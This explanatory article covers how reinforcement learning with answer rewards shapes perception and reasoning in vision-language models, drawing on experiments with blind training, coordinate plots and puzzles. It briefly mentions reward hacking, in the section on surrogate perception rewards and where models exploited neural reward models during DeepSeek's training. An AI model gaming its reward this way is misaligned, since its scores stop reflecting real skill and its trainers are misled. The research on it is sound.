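# Rewards for perception and intermediate outputs in the reinforcement learning of vision-language models

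## How vision-language models are trained with rewards

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and replies in text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, charts, diagrams and documents. Developers often finish training a VLM with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many responses to practice questions, a program scores them, and training makes responses like those that scored well more likely. The score usually depends on the final answer. But answering a question about an image also requires perception, which means extracting the relevant facts from the image, and a model can misread a diagram and still answer correctly. Since 2025, researchers have done much work on how scoring answers affects perception, and whether scoring perception directly works better.

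### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them along with the question and writes the response. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models used in many experiments on rewards. Their encoder cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide and computes a feature vector for each. The projector, a small two-layer network, compresses every two-by-two block of these vectors into one visual token, a design that the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) keeps for the next generation. Each visual token in Qwen2.5-VL therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 1,200 tokens. These enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A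 failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. Newer designs still pass each image through an encoder, including the Qwen3.5 models that *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) builds on, which learn natively from mixed text, images and video.

Reinforcement learning comes late in training. For Qwen3-VL, the developers first trained the projector alone, then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion tokens, then had the model imitate long worked solutions and the outputs of stronger models. They applied rewards only after these stages, so the rewards adjust a model that can already describe pictures reasonably well.

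When asked about a diagram, a VLM typically describes what it sees, reasons over that description and then answers. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that this order often arises by itself, and that some researchers now enforce it by asking for a separate description first. In *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took finished responses from Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and measured how the probability of each model's own tokens changed when the input was altered. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with figures, masking the image made the 7-billion-parameter model's description tokens about 19% less probable on (geometric) average, and its reasoning tokens only about 1% less probable. Deleting the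 description but keeping the image made the reasoning tokens about 12% less probable. The reasoning seems to get most of its information about the image from the written description, so an error in the description is likely to carry through.

*From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) sorts such errors into misidentified objects, wrong attributes such as colour or size, wrong spatial relations, wrong counts, and misread text or numbers. Misreadings often cause trouble in geometry problems, because a single misread label can make an otherwise sound solution wrong.

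### Turning a score into an update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a rule or checking program scores the response. Earlier methods used a second neural network for this, trained to predict which responses people prefer. For an image question the checker needs very little: the model writes its reasoning, puts its answer in a marked place, and the program compares that answer with the known one. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) writes the goal of training as

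$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(\hat{y}, y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer, $y$ for the correct one, and $R$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The average runs over the training questions and over the responses that the model samples. Neither the description nor the reasoning appears in $R$.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that most of this work uses to turn the scores into changes in the model. One round goes like this:

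1. The model writes a group of $G$ complete responses, called rollouts, to the same image and question. Sampling has a random element, so the rollouts differ.
2. The checker gives each rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$.
3. The algorithm computes each rollout's advantage, which expresses how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \mu)^2}$$

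4. The update pushes up the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and pushes down the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a negative one. A cap limits how much a single update can gain from shifting any token's probability, and many versions add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate instead, which saves memory and computation.

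If all rollouts for a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question (in practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Lopsided groups produce large advantages. With one right answer among 16 rollouts, the right one gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26, whereas an even split gives +1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases of GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation puts more weight on questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. A lucky right answer to a hard question can therefore get almost four times the advantage of a right answer in an evenly split group.

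**Standard GRPO gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage, $A_i$.** If a response has 600 tokens and the first 80 describe the diagram, the description gets the same advantage as the algebra and the answer. Implementations differ in how they average over tokens. The original version averages within each response first. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most current software libraries average over all tokens in the group, so longer responses count for more. Neither method treats description tokens differently from reasoning tokens.

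### Four rollouts on one geometry problem

Suppose a drawing shows a triangle with two angles marked 50° and 60°, and the question asks for the third angle. The options are 60°, 65°, 70° and 75°, and the correct answer is 70°. The model writes four rollouts.

| Rollout | Angles as read | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50° and 60° (correct) | 180 − 110 = 70 | 70° | 1 | +1 |
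| B | 80° and 60° (misread) | 180 − 140 = 40, which is not an option, so it guesses | 70° | 1 | +1 |
| C | 50° and 60° (correct) | 180 − 110 = 60, a slip | 60° | 0 | −1 |
| D | 60° and 60° (misread) | 180 − 120 = 60 | 60° | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. (Dividing by $G-1$ inside the standard deviation would give ±0.87, with the same signs.) The update makes rollout B's misreading of the figure more likely. It also makes rollout C's correct reading less likely, because C later subtracted incorrectly, and does the same to rollout D's correct arithmetic.

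These cases also occur in real responses. Jiang and colleagues show a GRPO-trained model that mistook expressions for side lengths for angles and still reached the right answer. In another response, the model misidentified a solid but gave the right formula for it. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, give a geometry problem in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned about a right triangle that is not in the figure and guessed the correct answer. After training on answer rewards, the model still cited a line segment that was not in the figure. They argue that such errors are hard to correct by training on answer rewards, and that this training may reinforce them. *NAS-PO* (2026) gives an example of the opposite case, rollout C, in which the model derived the correct radius from the figure and then overrode it without justification.

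It is harder to say how common lucky misreadings are. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) tested several models on 150 puzzle images of the sort found in IQ tests. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best at reasoning, got 41% right, and 29% of its correct answers contained a perception error. That is only about 18 responses from an older model, so the percentage is a rough indication, but it suggests that cases like rollout B occur in practice.

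Answer rewards can still improve perception. In the group of four, the two accurate readings receive +1 and −1, which cancel. Over thousands of questions they should not cancel, because a model that reads the figure correctly will usually answer correctly more often than one that misreads it. The strength of the signal depends on that gap. Multiple-choice options narrow it by letting a model that misread the figure guess the right answer, and weak reasoning narrows it by leading a model that read the figure correctly to a wrong one. On synthetic puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that answer rewards were less closely related to perception than to reasoning.

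### What a reward can score

The reward in the table is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Developers usually add a format reward for responses that follow a required layout, such as putting the reasoning and the answer each between their own markers. If all four rollouts follow the layout, each gets the same bonus, so the mean rises by that bonus and the advantages don't change. The format reward therefore only has an effect while some rollouts still break the layout, and it doesn't depend on whether the angles are right.

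A process reward scores the quality of steps before the answer. For example, a checker for the subtractions would pass A, B and D and fail C. In a variant of GRPO for such step-by-step scores, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards of the steps that follow it. A perception reward is a process reward for reading the image correctly. Suppose it is 1 if both angles are right and 0 otherwise, so that the four rollouts score 1, 0, 1 and 0. Adding it to the outcome reward with equal weight gives totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update no longer encourages the lucky misreading in B or discourages the accurate reading in C, but it doesn't encourage C's reading, because a single advantage still covers the entire response. If the perception score applied to the description's tokens alone, their advantage would be +1 in A and C and −1 in B and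 D.

The difficulty is knowing what the image contains. Researchers who generate images with a program have a record of the exact contents. For ordinary photographs and textbook figures, researchers must pay for annotations or use a surrogate perception reward, a substitute score such as another model's judgment of the description. A surrogate brings back some of the risk of reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

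A description can be scored on whether it is faithful, meaning true to the image, and whether it is sufficient, meaning it contains enough to answer the question. "The triangle has a 50° angle" is faithful but not sufficient if the question asks for the third angle. A description that gives both angles correctly but adds a line that is not in the drawing is sufficient but unfaithful. Rollout B's reading is neither faithful nor sufficient. Only sufficiency depends on the question, so the same description can be sufficient for one question and useless for another. Rewarding faithfulness alone would favour short, safe descriptions, while rewarding sufficiency alone would allow invented details that did not harm the answer. In their experiments on realistic images, Wu and colleagues checked for both at once by giving a larger VLM the image, the question and the description and having it return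 a single yes or no. This is simple to run, but a "no" does not distinguish an unfaithful description from an insufficient one.

### From text to images

These methods came from text-only models. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Late that year, *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR, using PPO to train language models on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, drew wide attention. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question, summed an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight, and did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during training.

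Researchers applied the recipe to images within months. According to Xiao and colleagues, Vision-RFT and R1-V used it for detecting and counting objects, and MM-Eureka and others used it for mathematics problems with figures. Detection suits a checker well because the answer itself states what the model perceived. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that assigns a reward of 1 when the region a model marks has an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.9 with the true region. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. The mathematics projects mostly kept the reward for a correct final answer, so the model's reading of the figure affected the reward only when it changed that answer.

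## Geometry problems with the images removed

If a model's reading of a figure affects its reward only by changing the answer, training could improve the answers without improving the reading. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Reward, Different Skills* by removing the figures from geometry problems during training and measuring how much of the improvement remained. About half remained in a model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly four fifths in one with 7 billion. They then built a training task whose reward scores only the final answer and its format. When they repeated the experiment on this task, almost none of the improvement remained.

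### Four training conditions

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams, using GRPO for 100 steps and a reward for correct answers. They froze the vision encoder and the projector, so only the language model changed. The runs differed in what came with each question:

- the real image;
- a caption in place of the image, which the untrained 3B model had written without seeing the question;
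- no image at all;
- a plain gray canvas.

Training without any visual information, as in the last two conditions, is called blind training. After training, every model was tested on the same 601 new problems, with the real images. The table gives averages over three runs per condition, as fractions of the problems, so +0.238 means 23.8 percentage points.

| Training condition | Gain, tested with real images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain, tested with no image |
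|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | +0.238 | 1 | +0.036 |
| Caption | +0.171 | 0.72 | +0.037 |
| No image | +0.137 | 0.57 | +0.044 |
| Gray canvas | +0.125 | 0.52 | +0.032 |

The untrained model scored 0.175 with images and 0.068 without them. At 7 billion parameters, with one run per condition, training on real images raised the number of correct answers from 141 to 290, and training on gray canvases raised it to 257. The gain from gray canvases (116) was therefore 78% of the gain from real images (149), with a 95% interval of 64% to 92%.

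Blind training improves the score partly by teaching the model to state its answer in a form the checker can find, but that doesn't account for most of the gain. The checker could already extract an answer from the untrained 3B model on 497 of the 601 problems, and on those problems the two blind conditions still recovered 51% and 54% of the gain from training with real images.

### Needing an image without learning from it

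The last column of the table is surprising compared with the second. A model trained without diagrams improves by 0.125 when tested with them, but hardly improves when tested without them.

To see how this could happen, suppose a model reads 60% of diagrams correctly and solves 30% of the problems whose diagrams it has read correctly. It then gets 18% of all problems right. Blind training can't teach it to read diagrams, but it can reward better algebra, a better choice of theorem and fewer unfinished solutions. If that raises its success rate on correctly read problems to 50%, its overall score rises to 30%, although its reading is no better. The score still collapses if the diagrams are removed at test time, because the model lacks the information it needs to apply its improved reasoning.

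Removing images at test time shows whether the model uses them, while removing them during training shows whether the model learned from them. Most published results include neither test. The two can give different results, because a model can use images at test time without having learned from them during training.

Blind training seems to get its reward from the text of the questions. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on physics and mathematics questions with every image replaced by a black one, then deleted increasing amounts of the text. Blind training still improved Qwen3-VL-4B by up to 26.6 points on MathVerse with a quarter of the text deleted, but the improvement was close to zero with all of it deleted. A large set of questions has typical answers, recurring formulas and, in multiple-choice sets, options to choose from, even if a single question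 may be impossible to answer without its figure.

Xiang and colleagues also tested whether training helps more when a problem depends more on its image. They wrote each physics problem in four versions, from text only to a single picture containing the whole problem. Training with images raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on the text version from 9.9% to 18.3%, and on the picture version from 6.4% to 10.8%. Blind training did slightly better on both, reaching 20.9% and 13.0%. The gap between the two versions grew from 3.5 points to 7.5 with images and 7.9 without. Because all the scores rose, the relative change was smaller, with accuracy on the picture version going from 65% of accuracy on the text version to 59% with images and 62% without. Still, if training with images had mainly improved perception, the gap should have narrowed. On some other physics tests, however, training with real images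 was clearly better than blind training.

Training with real images can also improve reasoning, because more rollouts reach the right answer and give the model useful feedback. The part of the gain that blind training fails to recover should therefore not be attributed entirely to perception. Finding out how perception changed requires measuring it separately.

### Reading a value and finding a point

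Ye and colleagues separate three tasks by how much help the model gets in finding what it has to read.

- In cued readout, a mark in the image shows the location, and the model reads the value there.
- In find-and-bind, the question names a point. The model has to find the point with that name and read its coordinate.
- In discovery, the question gives only a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate". The model has to work out which point that is before it can read anything.

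They scored the first two with counterfactual image pairs. The images in each pair differ in one fact and share a question whose correct answer depends on that fact. A pair counts only if the model answers correctly for both images. A model that ignores the image and always picks its most probable output gives the same answer twice, so it scores exactly zero. On ordinary tests, such a model can score above zero. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, the untrained 3B model scored 0.465 with images and 0.394 without them. Guessing would give 0.260, so the model kept about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy without the images.

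Training on Geometry3K improved the 3B model's cued readout in all three conditions. The score started at 0.320 and rose by 0.143 with real images, 0.138 with gray canvases and 0.108 with no images. Find-and-bind, which Ye and colleagues use as their main measure of grounding, hardly changed from its starting score of 0.455, rising by 0.018 with real images and falling by 0.028 with gray canvases. They measured discovery in 3B models trained on ViRL39K, a broader public collection of image questions. Discovery scores rose by roughly 0.04 to 0.10, and the blind models finished within 0.04 of the model trained on real images.

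Surprisingly, a model can get better at reading marked values by training on gray rectangles. Training most likely made an existing ability more reliable, since the blind runs contained nothing the model could have learned a new one from.

Answer rewards seem to push this model towards particular misreadings whether or not it sees the real images in training. Each of the three runs trained on gray images failed between 45 and 51 find-and-bind pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. All three runs gave the same wrong answer on 39 of the 40 individual images that they all got wrong. On 14 of those 39 images, they answered 1 when the correct coordinate was −1. At least one run trained on real images gave the same wrong answer as these runs on 29 of the 39 images.

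Results were better at 7 billion parameters. Training on real geometry images raised find-and-bind by 0.035, a gain that was small but distinguishable from zero, while gray-canvas training produced no clear change. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) report a more positive result in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*. They compared released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on geometry problems and found that reinforcement learning mainly improved perception, especially after fine-tuning on strong text-only solutions. But they had no blind-trained versions for comparison, so their result can't show how much of the improvement depended on training with images.

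### Four hundred steps with real images

Perception can degrade even when the training problems keep their images. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on real Geometry3K images for 400 steps in two independent runs, this time with a trainable vision encoder and a reward for both format and correctness.

| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Find-and-bind, run 1 | Find-and-bind, run 2 |
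|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.477 | 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| 300 | 0.464 | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.400 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.453 | 0.407 | 0.413 |

Accuracy on the geometry test more than doubled, from 0.175 to 0.436 and 0.453 in the two runs. The find-and-bind score first rose slightly, then fell below its starting level, to 0.407 and 0.413. Ye and colleagues call this grounding corrosion. In the first run, the geometry score was almost the same at steps 100 and 400, although 137 of the 601 problems had switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of three correct answers.

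The loss was modest. After training, the model solved 29 fewer of the 600 pairs in one run and 25 fewer in the other. The cause is unclear, because these runs were longer than the 100-step runs, trained the vision encoder, used unfiltered problems and had a different reward implementation, and no experiment varied these factors one at a time. The table does show that grounding can decline during training on real images while the answer score stays far above its starting point.

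*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar trade-off in a 7B model. Its score for outlining objects fell from 65.1 to 57.6 as its MathVerse score rose from 26.3 to 40.7. Mixing general image tasks back into the training prevented the loss.

### Making the answer depend on the image

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, reported that removing images or replacing them with blank ones barely hurt results with GRPO and improved them with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They responded by adding three terms to the training objective. The first favours responses whose probabilities change when part of the image is masked, and the second favours responses whose probabilities stay the same when noise is added. The third penalizes high uncertainty, because the model could otherwise satisfy the noise term by spreading its probabilities evenly.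 A 7B model trained this way averaged 69.7% accuracy over ten general and medical test sets, compared with 65.4% with GRPO. The masking term makes the model sensitive to the image, but the model can still misread it.

Ye and colleagues leave the objective alone and change the questions. Their rule is that a training task should be impossible to answer correctly without the visual skill one wants to develop, and should still be learnable. They check both conditions on the untrained 7B model by sampling 16 responses to each question with the image and 16 without. If $b_i$ is the success rate on question $i$ with the image and $q_{\text{blind},i}$ the success rate without it, then visual necessity is

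$$\Delta q_i = b_i - q_{\text{blind},i}.$$

A question counts as learnable if $0 < b_i < 1$, meaning that the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. This matters because GRPO learns from differences within a group. If each response is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With the groups of five used in training, about 94% of groups are mixed at $p = 0.5$, but fewer than 10% are at $p = 0.02$. Groups that aren't mixed give the model almost nothing to learn from.

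The training questions are about computer-drawn plots of labelled points. In one plot with eight points, the lowest is K8, at (−1, −1). The discovery question is: "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The answer is −1. A second plot, the twin, is identical except that K8 is at (6, −1), so the answer to the same question is 6. A rule that uses only the wording of the question can't give the right answer for both plots.

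| Task | Help given | Left to the model | Answers on the two plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued readout | K8's name and an arrow next to it | Read the coordinate | −1 and 6 |
| Find-and-bind | K8's name | Find K8, then read the coordinate | −1 and 6 |
| Discovery | Only the relation | Work out which point is lowest, then read its coordinate | −1 and 6 |
| Identification | Only the relation | Name the lowest point | K8 and K8 |

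Suppose the untrained model answers the discovery question correctly in 7 of 16 attempts with the first plot and in none without it. Visual necessity is then about 0.44, and about 93% of training groups would be mixed, so the question meets both criteria.

The pairs are divided equally among three kinds of change. In one third the target moves, in another a different point becomes the lowest, and in the rest the image changes but the answer stays the same. Without the last kind, a model could learn to change its answer whenever the image changes.

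The full set has 2,880 questions, half discovery and half identification, on plots with 8 or 12 points. Without images, the untrained model answered correctly in 133 of 46,080 attempts. The reward is the usual one, half for a correct answer and half for format. Each twin is an ordinary training question with its own group of rollouts, and the reward does not compare the two.

### Results on the coordinate plots

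The main test used new plots with 20 points, more than any plot in training. The 7B model's discovery accuracy rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 steps and 0.875 after 100. On the same plots, find-and-bind accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.950 and cued readout from 0.610 to 0.890, though training included neither task. Find-and-bind also improved on the separate set of pairs described earlier, from 0.768 to 0.948. Those pairs also show coordinate plots, so this improvement required little generalization. On marked plots and tables in other visual formats, scores changed by at most 0.053.

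The vision encoder was frozen again, so a given plot produced the same visual tokens before and after training. The language model got better at using them. The reward tracked this improvement poorly, passing 97% of its maximum by step 13 while discovery on unseen plots kept rising until about step 75.

Ye and colleagues then repeated their two removal tests. Replacing the plots with gray canvases at test time brought discovery to zero. Training on gray canvases for 30 steps and testing with real plots gave no gain in any of four runs, and on average the gray-trained models finished 0.354 below those trained on real plots. This is the reverse of the Geometry3K result, but the task's design made it likely. A model that can't see the plots almost never answers correctly, so the gray-trained model earned almost no reward for correctness and had little to learn from. The control confirms that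 the task can't easily be solved without the image, but it doesn't show what a model would learn if it could be.

A third control is more informative because the model keeps earning the reward. The training prompt contained the real plot and a caption that a larger model had written without seeing the question. From the caption alone, the untrained model could answer 58% of the discovery questions on 8-point plots and 44.5% of those on 12-point plots. By step 30, the model trained with captions earned as much reward for correctness as the one trained without them, about 0.97 to 0.99. When tested on 20-point plots with the image alone, it had gained 0.120 in accuracy, compared with 0.323 for the model trained without captions. Adding captions at test raised its accuracy, but it still scored below the other model using the image alone. This experiment is the paper's best evidence for its title,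 because the two models earned nearly the same reward for answering the same questions about the same plots, but the one trained without captions learned to find points much better.

The form of the question matters less. Ye and colleagues replaced the discovery questions in training with find-and-bind questions and kept the identification questions. Discovery accuracy ended only 0.042 lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero over three runs. A model that has learned to name the lowest point, and separately to find a named point and read its coordinate, can apparently combine these skills.

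### The cost of training only on plots

To avoid producing a model that can only read coordinate plots, Ye and colleagues mixed the plots with ordinary ViRL39K questions in different proportions, keeping total training fixed at 30 steps.

| Share of plots in training | Discovery gain on 20-point plots | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.509 |
| None | −0.010 | 0.548 |
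| One third | +0.275 | 0.519 |
| Two thirds | +0.270 | 0.522 |
| All | +0.330 | 0.419 |

Training on plots alone lowered accuracy on ordinary questions to 0.419, well below the untrained model. It also lowered accuracy from 0.682 to 0.532 on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, and from 0.536 to 0.457 on BLINK, a set of perception questions. The loss on ordinary questions was concentrated in the multiple-choice items, where accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.325, not far above guessing. The plots contain no multiple-choice questions, so part of the loss may come from the model getting worse at choosing among options rather than from worse perception.

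The one-third mixture avoids most of this. It gives more than 80% of the discovery gain and leaves the model's scores on all three ordinary tests about where they started. It still gives up some improvement, because ordinary training alone would have raised accuracy on ordinary questions to 0.548. Each row also comes from a single run, so small differences between the mixtures mean little.

It is uncertain how far the wider claim holds, partly because of the choice of models. Ye and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5-VL, in two sizes, and Xiang and colleagues also used Qwen models in their blind-training experiments. Some Qwen models are known to improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random or wrong, so they may be unusually easy to improve without useful information. There is some indirect evidence from other model families. With the images removed, Google's Gemma-3 kept about three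 quarters of its accuracy on ViRL39K questions with free-form answers, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Those models could therefore also earn rewards without the images, but nobody in these studies trained them to see whether they would improve.

The second is that the plots are synthetic and simple. The program that draws a plot specifies every fact in it and can change one at a time, which is much harder to do with photographs. Training on a second synthetic set, of 3,000 pairs, improved cued readout by 0.15 to 0.23 but did not change find-and-bind. Other researchers have built training tasks around planted caption errors or shuffled image patches, but without a blind-trained control.

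For ordinary images, a practical first step is measuring which existing questions need the image. *VisNec* (Dong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this for supervised training, in which a model imitates given answers. It measured how much harder the correct answer was to predict when the image was hidden, discarded examples where hiding it made no difference or helped, and kept those with the largest difference within each type of question. Some of the discarded examples were plainly wrong, such as an indoor scene labelled as outdoors. Training on the selected 15% of 665,000 examples matched the average performance of training on all of them. Nobody has yet shown that selecting photographs this way makes answer rewards teach perception, as they did on the coordinate plots.

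## Graph colouring and Sudoku: why answer rewards favour reasoning over perception

The coordinate plots taught perception because the model could almost never answer without reading them. Ordinary questions depend less strictly on perception, and reinforcement learning on them tends to improve reasoning more than perception. To find out why, Wu and colleagues used two kinds of puzzle, graph colouring and Sudoku, that let them score the two skills separately. The answer reward followed the quality of the reasoning more closely than the quality of the perception. Adding a reward for correct perception raised the share of puzzles solved in three of four settings. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions also favours reasoning, but for a different reason.

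### Puzzles with a known transcription

Each puzzle starts as text, and a program draws it as an image. In graph colouring, the text is a list of the edges in a random graph with seven to nine nodes. The model must colour the nodes with as few colours as possible without giving two connected nodes the same colour. In Sudoku, the text is the partly filled grid, and the program assembles the image from scans of handwritten digits. The model transcribes the image into text, writes a separating marker, and then reasons to a solution. Because the original text contains everything needed to solve the puzzle, a program can check the transcription against it and the solution against the puzzle's rules.

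This gives three scores:

- Perception accuracy is the share of transcriptions that match the original exactly. A single missing edge counts as a failure.
- Reasoning accuracy is the share of puzzles the model solves when it is handed the correct transcription and continues from there.
- End-to-end accuracy is the share it solves when it has to do both steps itself.

Checking the reasoning against the model's own transcription would take less work, but it would favour models whose mistakes make the puzzle easier. For example, a graph is easy to colour if the transcription omits half its edges. Supplying the correct transcription avoids this because every model then reasons about the same puzzle.

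A wrong transcription doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. If the model overlooks an edge between two nodes that it colours differently anyway, its solution is still valid. In one of the less successful training runs, the model solved 13.2% of the graphs, but only 2.2% of its transcriptions were exact. At least 11% of its responses were therefore correct answers that followed a wrong transcription, like rollout B in the triangle example.

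Wu and colleagues trained two 2-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, separately on each kind of puzzle. They used 2,000 puzzles of each kind for fine-tuning, 16,000 for reinforcement learning and 500 for testing.

### Token imbalance in fine-tuning

Before training, both models scored close to zero on perception and reasoning. They learned to imitate solutions that gave the correct transcription followed by reasoning from Qwen3-32B, a larger text-only model. Fine-tuning raised reasoning accuracy by 44 to 68 points. On Sudoku, perception accuracy rose by 9.8 points in Qwen and 0.2 points in InternVL.

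The transcriptions are much shorter than the reasoning, making up only 2.2% of the tokens in the graph solutions and 2.5% in the Sudoku solutions. The usual training loss averages over all tokens, so an error in the transcription has little influence on it. When Qwen trained on graphs, the transcription accounted for 1.3% of the loss and 8.5% of the size of the gradient, which determines how the model's parameters change.

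To test whether this imbalance was the cause, Wu and colleagues averaged the loss over each part separately and combined the two averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \lambda\, \bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{perception}} + (1-\lambda)\, \bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

Ordinary training corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.02. Among values from 0.1 to 0.9, the best one raised end-to-end accuracy by 10 to 14 points in all four settings. Accuracy rose from 9.8% to 21.0% for Qwen on graphs, and from 0.8% to 14.6% for InternVL on Sudoku. Larger values of $\lambda$ improved perception further but left reasoning weaker after the same number of training steps, so a moderate value worked best. A preliminary round of training on transcription alone didn't remove this trade-off.

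The best value also depended on the model and the puzzle. A method called NGDiff avoids the search by recomputing the weight for every batch from the gradients $g_p$ and $g_r$ of the two parts:

$$\lambda = \frac{1/\lVert g_p\rVert}{1/\lVert g_p\rVert + 1/\lVert g_r\rVert}.$$

The part with the smaller gradient gets the larger weight, so both parts contribute equally to the model's updates. This weighting did at least as well as the best fixed weight in every setting, reaching 25.0% for Qwen on graphs.

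### The same remedy under reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from fine-tuned models whose perception and reasoning accuracies were about equal. After 100 steps with a reward for correct answers, reasoning had again improved more than perception in all four settings. The imbalance in tokens also grew. For Qwen on graphs, the transcription fell from 2.2% to 1.5% of the response.

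If that imbalance were the main cause, giving the transcription more weight should have helped again. Wu and colleagues applied the same weighting to the GRPO update for Qwen on graphs.

| Weight on transcription | End-to-end | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO (about 0.02) | 18.8% | 22.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.1 | 17.8% | 15.4% | 29.8% |
| 0.2 | 17.4% | 14.2% | 26.6% |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 2.2% | 18.8% |

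Every score fell, and perception fell most. The result probably differs from fine-tuning because the target transcription in fine-tuning is always correct, so a larger weight pushes the model harder towards the correct reading. In GRPO, the weight multiplies an advantage that comes from the answer. Rollout B's misreading has an advantage of +1 and rollout C's accurate reading has −1, so multiplying both by five pushes the model five times harder towards the misreading and away from the accurate one.

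Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens isn't the main problem in reinforcement learning. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because even the smallest weight they tried was a large change. The transcription contains 2.2% of the tokens, so a weight of 0.1 multiplies those tokens' advantages by about 4.5, and a weight of 0.5 by about 23. Changes of that size could destabilize training even if the advantages pointed in the right direction.

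Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* that gentler reweighting can help Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They treated a token as perceptual if removing the image changed its probability a lot, and as a reasoning token if the model was very uncertain when choosing it. Training on only the most perceptual 20% of tokens lowered accuracy on MathVerse from 46.2% in the untrained model to 38.6%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 50.8%. Training on the top 30% of each type, with perceptual tokens at half the weight of reasoning tokens, raised it to 53.0%. But when perceptual tokens had one and a half times the weight of reasoning tokens, accuracy was 49.6%, slightly below ordinary GRPO. The method also ignores tokens in neither group, so some of the gain may come from dropping uninformative tokens.

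### How closely the reward follows each skill

Wu and colleagues call the second explanation reward coupling. A correct transcription earns the answer reward only if the reasoning after it also succeeds, so the reward is a noisy signal about perception. They measured the noise by sampling 2,500 rollouts in each setting and computing Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The answer reward had a correlation of 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning, but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception.

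In the triangle example, the correlation between the reward and an accurate reading of the angles is 0, because one accurate reading led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. The reward's correlation with correct subtraction is about 0.58. An update based on those four rollouts would teach the model something about subtraction but not about reading angles.

The figures for reasoning are probably too high because of how Wu and colleagues had to measure it. They couldn't score an existing rollout by giving the model the correct transcription, since that requires a new response. They instead counted the reasoning as correct if it solved the puzzle as the model had transcribed it. But a Sudoku grid with a misread digit often has no solution, so even good reasoning is marked wrong. The reasoning and the answer are therefore marked correct in almost the same cases, which may explain a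 correlation as high as 1.00. The figures for perception don't have this problem, and they are low enough to support the main point on their own.

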